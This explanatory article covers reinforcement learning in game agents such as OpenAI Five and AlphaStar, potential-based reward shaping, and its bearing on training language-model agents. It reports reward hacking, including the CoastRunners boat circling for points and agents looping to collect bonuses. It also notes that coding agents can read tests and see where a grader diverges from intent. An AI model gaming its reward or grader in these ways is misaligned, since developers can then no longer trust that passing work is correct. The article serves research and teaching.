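# What Large-Scale Multiplayer Game Agents Revealed About Reward Shaping and Emergent Strategy

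## The game agents and how they were trained

Between 2017 and 2019, the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind trained neural networks to play complicated multiplayer games. The best known are OpenAI Five, which played the team battle game Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II. Another project trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world, and a fourth trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. All four projects relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score.

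The projects left detailed records of reward shaping and emergent strategies. Reward shaping is the practice of adding rewards for intermediate events so that an agent learns faster. Emergent strategies are behaviours that nobody programmed and that arose as agents adapted to one another. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at writing code, browsing the web and carrying out long tasks. How far the lessons from the games apply to language models depends on what the two kinds of training have in common.

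### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online tutorial, describes the method as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state of the world, and takes an action. The environment changes and returns a reward, which is a number. The policy is the function that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. In all the projects here, it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action, so the agent keeps trying different actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single match.

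Training aims at the highest expected return, the total reward over an episode. Many systems discount rewards that come later:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and small changes in it have a large effect. OpenAI (2018), a progress report from when OpenAI Five was beating amateur teams, describes raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. At seven or eight decisions a second, this increased the time it takes a future reward to lose half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes.

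The policy gradient turns rewards into changes in the network. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the tutorial, derives it. The current policy plays a batch of episodes, and training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Rₜ ]

J is the expected return, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, Rₜ is the sum of rewards from step t onward, and E is the average over episodes. The game's rules determine which situation follows which, but they do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the derivative. The learner therefore needs no model of the game and can estimate the derivative from the episodes it plays and the rewards it receives.

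Raw returns make a noisy signal, since a strong position wins whatever the agent does next. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, usually the value V(s), which is the expected return from situation s under the current policy. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that situation, the difference

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

is the advantage of the action: how much better it is than what the policy does on average. Say a win pays 1, a loss pays 0, and the policy wins 70% of the time from some position. A win from there yields an estimated advantage of 0.3 and a loss yields −0.7. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and cuts the noise. The value itself has to be learned, so a second network, or a second output of the same one, learns to predict it during training. OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents used a popular algorithm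 of this family, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

Even with a good baseline, a win after thousands of decisions makes the agent more likely to repeat nearly all of them, including the blunders. Only averaging over a very large number of matches separates the good moves from the bad. Working out which action caused a reward is called credit assignment. It is harder on a team, because a teammate may have caused the reward.

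A sparse reward, given only for the final outcome, makes credit assignment very hard. A dense or shaped reward is also given for events along the way, such as collecting gold or destroying a tower, so it comes sooner after the action that earned it. But it also gives the agent something other than winning to maximise. Gold is a proxy, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of what the designer wants.

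Agents learning multiplayer games also need opponents. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents are always about as strong as it is. OpenAI Five started from random parameters. According to OpenAI, its heroes wandered aimlessly around the map in the first games, gathered resources and contested the middle of the map after several hours, and followed basic human strategies after several days. The current policy played itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%, a mix the team adopted to stop the range of strategies from collapsing.

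Self-play suits zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Shaped rewards may not be zero-sum, even though winning and losing are, because both teams can collect gold without fighting each other. OpenAI therefore subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each agent's own.

### The four games

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, earns gold by killing the small computer-controlled creatures that march on each base, and spends it on items that strengthen the hero. A team wins by destroying the "ancient", a structure in the enemy base. Each side sees only the area around its own units and buildings. A typical match lasts 45 minutes, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the main paper on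 OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 steps per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. At each step it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero.

StarCraft II is usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races with different units and begins with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for constructing buildings and raising armies. A player who loses every building loses the game. Much of the skill is in scouting, because the enemy's preparations are mostly hidden. A game takes around ten minutes and thousands of actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* estimates that there are about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Strategies also beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so there may be no single best plan.

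*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI built in a physics simulator. One to three hiders and one to three seekers play among walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders try to stay out of the seekers' line of sight, and seekers try to keep them in view. Agents can move, grab an object, or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40% of them, which gives the hiders time to run or rearrange the objects.

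Capture the Flag is a five-minute team game. A player runs to the enemy base, touches the flag to pick it up, and carries it home. The capture counts only if the player's own flag is at its base. Tagging an opponent makes them drop any flag they are carrying and sends them back to their base after a delay. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the version used at DeepMind, in which every match took place on a newly generated map. Each agent saw only the pixels of its own first-person view and the points it scored.

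### Scale and results

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | Hide-and-seek | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Trained June 2018 to April 2019 | 44 days of league training; published 2019 | Published 2019 | Preprint 2018 |
| Agents | One policy, copied to all five heroes | 12 in training at once; almost 900 players created | One policy shared by 2 to 6 agents | 30 trained together |
| Source of reward | Winning, plus hand-set rewards for game events | Winning or losing, plus rewards for following human strategies | Whether any hider is in view | Game points, with weights evolved to favour winning |
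| Human data | Only to vary item purchases in training | 971,000 replays | None | None |
| Scale | About 770 petaflop/s-days | 32 AI chips per agent | More than 380 million games | 450,000 games |
| Headline result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Six stages of strategy and counter-strategy | Higher win rate than strong human players |
| Main source | Berner and colleagues | Vinyals and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Jaderberg and colleagues |

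OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. By then it had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. According to the announcement of the win (OpenAI, 2019), the agent had gained about 45,000 years of self-play experience in ten months.

During the ten months of training, the team kept changing the rewards, the network and the version of the game. It performed more than twenty "surgeries", operations that carry a trained network over into a new design without losing its skill. Afterwards it trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch in the final set-up. Rerun needed two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, and it won over 98% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested many of their design choices separately, because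 each full run cost too much. The paper's smaller controlled comparisons are therefore better evidence about cause and effect than the main run.

OpenAI also let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although humans abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games. OpenAI Five was superhuman at a somewhat reduced version of Dota 2. It played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts bought its items and ran its courier.

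Before any reinforcement learning, DeepMind trained AlphaStar to imitate human players, using replays from the top 22% of the ladder. According to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), the agent played better than 84% of active players after imitation alone. It then trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days in a league of current and frozen agents, some of which were trained specifically to beat others. The main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount because the aim was to win, regardless of how quickly.

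Each final agent played only 30 games on the official server, anonymously and under a cap of 22 actions per five seconds. The agents reached Grandmaster, the top division, with all three races. The 99.8% figure compares them with about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Vinyals and colleagues point out that this anonymous test does not measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

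DeepMind did run a test of that kind on the Capture the Flag agents. Two professional games testers played a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours, talking freely, and still won only 25% of games. In the main tournament, on maps that were new to both sides, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Some of the margin came from faster reactions and better accuracy. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48% for humans. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to human level, the agents' win rate fell but stayed above the humans'.

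Hide-and-seek had no human benchmark, and its result is the order in which strategies appeared. The network had 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 159 million for OpenAI Five. The agents reached the fourth of the six stages of strategy after 132 million games, which the simulator ran in 34 hours.

### Training a language-model agent

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Wolfe's *Policy Gradients* starts from the same objective as the game projects, the expected return of sampled trajectories, and treats policy gradients as the foundation of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

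Before using any reward, developers pretrain the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. They then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its prediction becomes the reward. AI judgments can replace the human ones: another model compares the answers, or scores them against written principles. Either way the judge is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far from ordinary text may find answers that the judge overrates. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty and maximise

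E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the judge's score, π₀ is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the price of moving away from it. AlphaStar's training included a penalty of the same type, which tied it to the policy that had imitated humans.

For mathematics and programming, a program can often check an attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against a test suite. This is a verifiable reward, and it is usually sparse, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A common method samples several attempts at the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline, instead of a learned value function. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.25. These values are often rescaled. In the simplest version, every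 token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sound step or a mistake. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the attempts provide no training signal.

A language-model agent uses tools over many steps. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output as text, and the model continues until it submits its work. One task can take hundreds of tool calls but receive only a single grade at the end. This creates the same credit assignment problem as in Dota 2, where it is hard to tell which of many actions led to the result.

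### Four differences from the game agents

OpenAI Five, the hide-and-seek agents and the Capture the Flag agents began with random play and had to find every useful behaviour by trial and error. Language-model agents have already been trained on human text when reinforcement learning begins. They can write a plausible program before receiving any reward, and their training text describes many strategies, including dishonest ones. AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate human games, is a partial exception among the game agents and so the closest precedent for language-model agents.

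Language models are also trained on less reliable rewards than the game agents were. A game engine detects when the ancient falls in Dota 2 or a player loses their last building in StarCraft II, and that final result is what the designers care about. Only the games' shaped rewards were proxies, whereas for a language model even the final verdict is typically a proxy. A human or AI judge reports an impression, and a test suite checks only the cases somebody thought to include, so code can pass every test and still be wrong.

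Most language-model tasks, such as fixing a bug or answering a question, have no opponent to improve along with the agent and exploit its bad habits. Developers have to choose the problems and keep them at a useful difficulty, which self-play did automatically for the game agents.

Unlike the game agents, a language-model agent can read and reason about its task and its grader. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers per step describing the state of the match, but it had no text explaining its reward and couldn't have read any. A coding agent reads its instructions in plain language, can sometimes open the test files, and can reason in writing about what the grader will check. It may therefore work out where the reward differs from its intended purpose before acting, whereas the game agents found such gaps by acting and being rewarded.

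## When extra rewards change what an agent learns to do

Reward shaping is a common reason that agents are rewarded for something other than what their designers want. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, defines shaping as adding a term F to the task reward R. The agent trains on R + F, but its designers still judge it on R alone.

Changing the task means replacing the task reward, R, so that the agent trains only on the new reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works this way. A curriculum keeps the reward the same and changes which problems the agent practises on, usually from easy to hard. A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and shrinks as they become familiar. Bahrpeyma counts it as shaping because developers add it to the task reward, but it depends on what the agent has already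 seen, not on progress in the task.

### A bonus for going in circles

Suppose an agent starts at A, from which it can only go to B. From B it can go back to A or on to the goal, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and going back and forth forever is worth nothing.

To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each arrival at B. Finishing now earns 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. Going back and forth forever earns the bonus on every second step:

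1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

An agent that learned this task perfectly would never reach the goal. A bonus below about 0.63 would have been safe, because finishing would then earn more than looping. That limit falls as the discount factor γ rises and the agent gives more weight to future rewards. It is about 0.06 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.002 at 0.9997, the value OpenAI Five reached.

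OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the course and get nothing directly for making progress around it. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

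DeepMind (2020) presents the boat as an example of shaping that changed the optimal policy. The example fits Bahrpeyma's definition only loosely, since OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, with no separate reward for finishing. But as in the example with A and B, the agent can earn more reward by collecting a small reward repeatedly than by completing the course.

Giving each bonus only once stops the looping. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route an agent prefers. Suppose there were also a direct path from A to the goal, worth 3, compared with 2.7 for going through B. A single bonus of 1 at B raises the longer route to 3.7, so the agent takes the detour.

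### Shaping that cancels out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that avoids these problems. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding the shaping reward F does not change which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer picks.

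The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards along a path. Over the first three moves, with discounting, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. Over T moves, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In an endless task, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return. The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

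In the example, let Φ(B) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. Arriving at B now adds 0.9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 1. A round trip from A has a discounted return of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, while finishing has a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.7.

| Value from A | No shaping | Bonus of 1 at B | Potential of 1 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Loop forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

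Potential is much like height on a hillside, where a walker who returns to the start has climbed as much as they have descended. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) develops this analogy and treats potential-based shaping as a gradient, as in vector calculus.

The rule about final states is easy to break by accident. Suppose the agent could also fall from B into a pit, which ends the episode with no reward, and the designer gave the pit a potential of 4. The shaped reward would be 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 for falling in and 3 − 1 = 2 for reaching the goal.

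Ng, Harada and Russell stated the theorem for agents that see the full state, but players of Dota 2 and StarCraft II see only part of it. The potentials still cancel along every path, whatever the agent can see. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this to extend the guarantee to agents with a limited view.

The potential-based form is also necessary when the designer knows nothing about how the task works, because no other bonus based only on the agent's moves is certain to preserve the best policy. The proof shows how to construct, for any other such bonus, a task in which it changes the best policy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) adapts this proof to games. From the first of three states, the agent can go straight to the last or take a detour through the second.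 Suppose the detour collects Δ more in bonuses than the direct route, and the task itself gives a reward of Δ/2 for going straight. The direct route is better by Δ/2 without the bonuses, but the detour is better by Δ/2 with them.

A designer who knows the task has more freedom. In the example, finishing would still have been the best choice with a plain bonus of 0.5 at B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Another option is to shrink the bonus to zero by the end of training, one of several methods that *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews.

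### Shaping with several agents

When several agents learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual standard is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, shaping shifts an agent's return by the same amount whichever policy it follows, so a change of policy that did not increase its return before shaping still does not. This holds even if agents have different potentials or some have none.

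But most games have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. After the risky choice, each agent picks *a* or *b*, and they gain 10 if their picks match and lose 10 if they differ. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either *a* or *b*.

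The researchers trained pairs of agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. Without shaping, the agents learned to match 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, and one that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%. The badly shaped agents all settled for the safe option after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping, so fast, stable learning does not show that the shaping was good.

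The agents never settled on mismatching, which is not an equilibrium, even with the bad potential. Devlin and Kudenko then tried ordinary bonuses, including one of 30 for reaching the mismatched state, and the agents learned to mismatch. That bonus turned a loss of 10 into a gain of 20, twice the original reward for matching.

The guarantee also does not cover rewarding one agent for another's success. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Giving each player the sum of both rewards changes the game and makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium, which may be what the designer wants.

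### Limits of the theorem

The theorem concerns the policies that are optimal once learning is complete. Training on a hard task stops well before then, and the policy the agent has reached by that point depends heavily on the potential. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora that helps explain why. For simple learners that keep a table of action values, shaping has the same effect as using Φ(s) as the initial estimate of how good each state is. The agent therefore starts with good estimates if the potential is good, and otherwise has to unlearn bad ones.

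The ideal potential is the optimal value function, the expected return from each state under the best policy. In the example, that is 2.7 at A and 3 at B. Going from A to B then gives a reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0, and going from B to the goal gives 3 − 3 = 0. Going back from B to A gives an immediate reward of −0.57. The agent could find the best policy by looking one step ahead, with no credit assignment problem left. But as Lu and colleagues note, calculating these values requires a model of the environment, and a designer who already had them would leave the agent little to learn. In practice, the potential has to be an approximation based on what the designer knows about the task.

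Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the approximation matters. Their agent had to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with one opening, and it could see only the 7 × 7 block of squares around it. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest safe path. A third set of agents received a plain bonus for every move that brought them closer in a straight line, with no penalty for moving away. The researchers trained each version ten times.

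| Extra reward | Success after training | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 of 10 | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 of 10 | 29% |
| Plain bonus for getting closer | 0% | 10 of 10 | 8% |

The agents with the plain bonus spent their time going in circles, so they rarely died. They behaved the same way in a second maze without lava, where all ten runs also failed. The two potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, but only the shortest-path potential helped. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit over no shaping, since it draws the agent towards the lava and contains no information about where the opening is.

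The early deaths follow from the rule that final states have zero potential. The potentials in this experiment rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava, which also ends the episode, had to be 0 as well. Halfway along, with the straight-line potential, stepping into the lava gave an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal. But an agent that has barely started learning has no good estimate of the rewards it is giving up, so shaping that preserves the optimal policy can still lead it into the lava.

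Shaping can hurt learning even when the potential is accurate. In the maze without lava, Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agent's view to 5 × 5 squares. Three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten runs without shaping succeeded. A follow-up experiment did not find the cause. The experiments used small grids and few runs, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger tasks.

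*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two kinds of shaping on a much more complex problem, controlling a humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, but it was far less sensitive to the size of the rewards. The theorem would suggest this, because doubling every potential gives another valid potential, whereas doubling a plain bonus can change which behaviour is best, as it does in the example when the bonus rises from 0.5 to 1.

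Some researchers now try to get the necessary knowledge from other models. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to build the potential and keeps improving it during training. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the original theorem from fixed potentials to ones that change over time. The extra reward for each move must then be γ times the new state's potential when the agent arrives, minus the old state's potential when the agent left it. If the model misjudges the task, the agent may learn slowly, but the optimal policy stays the same.

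Designers of large systems often give up the guarantees of potential-based shaping and tune plain bonuses by hand. OpenAI modelled OpenAI Five's reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but acknowledged that its guarantees did not apply.

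## The rewards the game projects used

OpenAI Five trained on 21 weighted rewards, only one of which was for winning. Berner and colleagues chose the rewards at the start of the project, using their knowledge of Dota 2 to pick events that players generally consider good or bad.

### OpenAI Five's reward table

These are the main weights. A solo reward goes to one hero, and a team reward goes in full to all five.

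| Event | Weight | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Removing all of the enemy ancient's health | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a dead hero | 5 | Team |
| Losing the courier, which delivers items | −2 | Team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | Solo |
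| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | Solo |
| Gaining or losing health | 2 for a full health bar | Solo |
| Dying | −1 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Landing the killing blow on an enemy creep (a "last hit") | −0.16 | Solo |
| Killing one's own creep to deny the enemy its gold | 0.15 | Solo |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | Solo |

Winning gives each hero a total reward of 10, including the reward for destroying the ancient, which a team must do to win. This is a modest reward, since a hero receives 6 for gathering 1,000 gold at the start of a match.

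Kills and last hits are good play, but their weights are negative to correct for double counting. Killing a hero brings gold and experience, which already earn rewards. Suppose a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience points. These are worth 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, and the correction of −0.6 lowers the total to 1.6. The agent still gains from the kill, but has less reason to neglect everything else to chase kills.

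The sign of the last-hit weight differs between two versions of the reward table, and neither document explains the change. Berner and colleagues treat the weight as a correction that lowers the total reward for a last hit to about 0.4. An earlier version of the table, posted by a team member in *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), lists the weight as +0.16.

Health has a curved scale. If x is the fraction of health a hero has left, its value is

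(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

With the weight of 2, falling from full health to 90% lowers the reward by about 0.10, while losing the last 10% lowers it by about 0.44, not counting the death penalty. The team set this curve once and never tuned it.

Several of these rewards break the conditions of the shaping theorem. Gold is the simplest case, because a hero that loses gold keeps the reward for it and earns the reward again by replacing the gold.

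### Subtraction and time weighting

OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own to stop the two teams from forming a truce in which both gather gold. Self-play makes such a truce more likely, because the same network controls both sides. Gathering 1,000 gold earns a hero a reward of 6, so if all ten heroes do it, each gets 6 − 6 = 0. If one team's heroes gather 1,000 each and the other's gather 800, the first five get 1.2 each and the others get −1.2. The ten rewards always add up to zero, so the teams cannot raise the total by cooperating.

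The subtraction also creates rewards for defence. When a tower worth 2.25 falls, every defender loses 2.25, so saving a tower is worth as much as destroying one. dfarhi gives this as a second reason for the method. Similarly, a dead hero's penalty of 1 lowers its team's average by 0.2, which adds 0.2 to the reward of each opponent.

Even with the subtraction, the shaped reward isn't equivalent to winning, because a team can earn reward by gathering gold faster than its opponents, whether or not it uses the gold to end the game.

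A second adjustment deals with the length of a match. Heroes become much stronger as a game goes on, and a hero who struggled to kill one creep at the start may later kill many with a single stroke. Most of the reward would therefore come late, and training would neglect the opening. To prevent this, OpenAI multiplied each reward by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the match began. A reward keeps 60% of its weight at 10 minutes, 36% at 20 minutes, 21.6% at 30 minutes and about 10% at 45 minutes.

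The final version did not apply the time factor to the reward for winning. As a side effect, winning mattered more relative to everything else the longer a match went on. The win reward of 5 was worth about two of the towers with the smallest reward at the start of a match, and about 22 of them at 45 minutes. In dfarhi's earlier description the factor applied to every reward, so a victory worth 10 at the start would have been worth 3.6 at 20 minutes and only 1 at 45. That version gave agents a reason to win quickly and to delay a defeat.

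### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues tested whether the agent needed the extra rewards by running a small experiment with a reward based only on winning or losing. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system they scaled so that a random player scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of the time. The agent reached 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written bot that could beat beginners but not amateurs, and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions.

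The agent did better than the researchers had expected, but it learned much more slowly than an agent with the shaped reward. It played the opening poorly but learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game. Credit assignment would explain this, since fewer other decisions come between a late fight and the result.

The comparison changed the horizon as well as the reward. The horizon is roughly how far ahead future rewards still carry much weight. It was 180 seconds for the agent with the shaped reward, and the team raised it to an hour for the run rewarded only for winning. An agent rewarded only at the end needs to look further ahead, but a longer horizon also makes the training signal noisier, and that noise may have caused some of the slowdown.

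An earlier experiment points the same way. OpenAI trained its one-against-one Dota bot on wins and losses alone, and the bot learned about ten times more slowly than usual and stalled for a while partway through. It still reached the level of semi-professional players, with a rating of 70 compared with 90 for the best bot trained on shaped rewards. (These ratings are on a different scale from those of the five-player agent.)

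DeepMind got the opposite result in Capture the Flag, where agents rewarded only for the outcome of the match learned nothing. The discount factor may explain the difference. Jaderberg and colleagues used γ = 0.99 with 15 decisions a second, so a reward's weight halves with every 4.6 seconds of delay. One minute before the end of a match, a win counts for about 0.01% of its full value. Agents could hardly have learned from a reward discounted this heavily, so their failure doesn't show that wins are too sparse a reward for the game.

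### The lane penalty

Partway through the project, the team noticed that all five heroes tended to stay together in one of the three lanes, the paths that connect the bases, and fight any opponents they met. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. Small changes in behavior didn't break this habit, because a hero that left the group would weaken it before learning to use an empty lane well.

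OpenAI responded with another reward. At the start of each training game, it assigned every hero at random to one or more lanes and told the agent the assignment. Until a randomly chosen time in the game, heroes lost 0.15 for each second they spent outside their lanes. Seven seconds outside its lanes reduced a hero's reward by more than dying did. In matches against people, the team allowed every hero into every lane.

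Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without the lane assignments and found little difference. The penalty had addressed a real problem, but agents trained without it apparently overcame the problem too.

Something similar happened with creep blocking, in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down. OpenAI gave its one-against-one bot a special reward for this. Then a team member left a two-against-two agent training while on holiday, and it learned creep blocking without that reward. Both cases suggest that some of the hand-made rewards saved training time at most. They don't show whether this is also true of the basic rewards for gold, health and towers, because the team never removed those one at a time.

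### An improvement that training missed

While debugging a failed surgery, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the modified agent won about 55% of its games against the unmodified version.

The parameters were left over from an experiment with team spirit, the setting that controls how far heroes share their rewards. For a short period, OpenAI randomly chose one of four team spirit values for each game. It indicated the value to the network with one of four lists of 128 numbers, which training adjusted along with the network's other parameters. When OpenAI dropped the experiment, it could not easily remove the extra inputs with its surgery tools, so it left one of the lists permanently in place.

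From then on, the list had no information to convey. The first layer of the network multiplied its inputs by a matrix W and added a constant vector B. If g is the real observation and E is the leftover list, the layer computed

W₁g + W₂E + B

where W₁ and W₂ are the parts of the matrix that apply to g and E. Since E is the same at every step of every game, W₂E + B is just another constant. The network could have produced exactly the same behaviour without E by learning a different B. There was no reason to expect zero to be a special value, and a random change to a trained network nearly always makes it worse. The team tried moving the 128 numbers in other directions, and the agent played worse each time. Only moving them towards zero helped, and Berner and colleagues do not know why.

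The paper suggests that ten months of training had not found the improvement because the modified agent won more often but earned about the same shaped reward. Training adjusts parameters to increase the shaped reward, so nothing pushed these ones towards zero.

This may seem strange, since winning is part of the shaped reward. But it is a small part. After the subtraction, a win gives each hero 5 and a loss costs each hero 5. Going from an even record to winning 55% of games is therefore worth

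0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5

per hero per game. A hero earns the same amount from 83 gold at the start of a match. If the modified agent was slightly worse at collecting gold, or slightly more careless with its health, this would have been enough to cancel the gain from winning more often. Random variation between games could also have hidden it.

Another possible explanation is that the benefit appeared only after a jump all the way to zero, whereas training moves parameters in small steps. In that case, even a reward based purely on winning might not have led training there.

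If the team's explanation is right, the accident shows a subtler problem with proxies than the boat that circled a lagoon for points. OpenAI Five played excellent Dota without exploiting its reward, and behaviour that earned more reward generally also won more games. But reward matched winning only approximately, and once the agent was strong, the remaining improvements were no larger than the mismatch. The team found this by also measuring how often the agent won, since the reward alone would not have revealed it.

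### Fading the rewards out

One way to limit such errors is to use shaped rewards only at the beginning of training. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) did this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, where simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies competed one-on-one. In one game they wrestled in a ring, and in another a kicker took penalties against a goalkeeper. The winner usually received 1,000 points and the loser −1,000.

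The bodies began with random movements and couldn't even stand, so they would almost never have scored a goal by chance. The researchers therefore gave them a dense reward at every step for basic skills such as staying upright, moving forward and approaching the ball. They phased it out according to

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R

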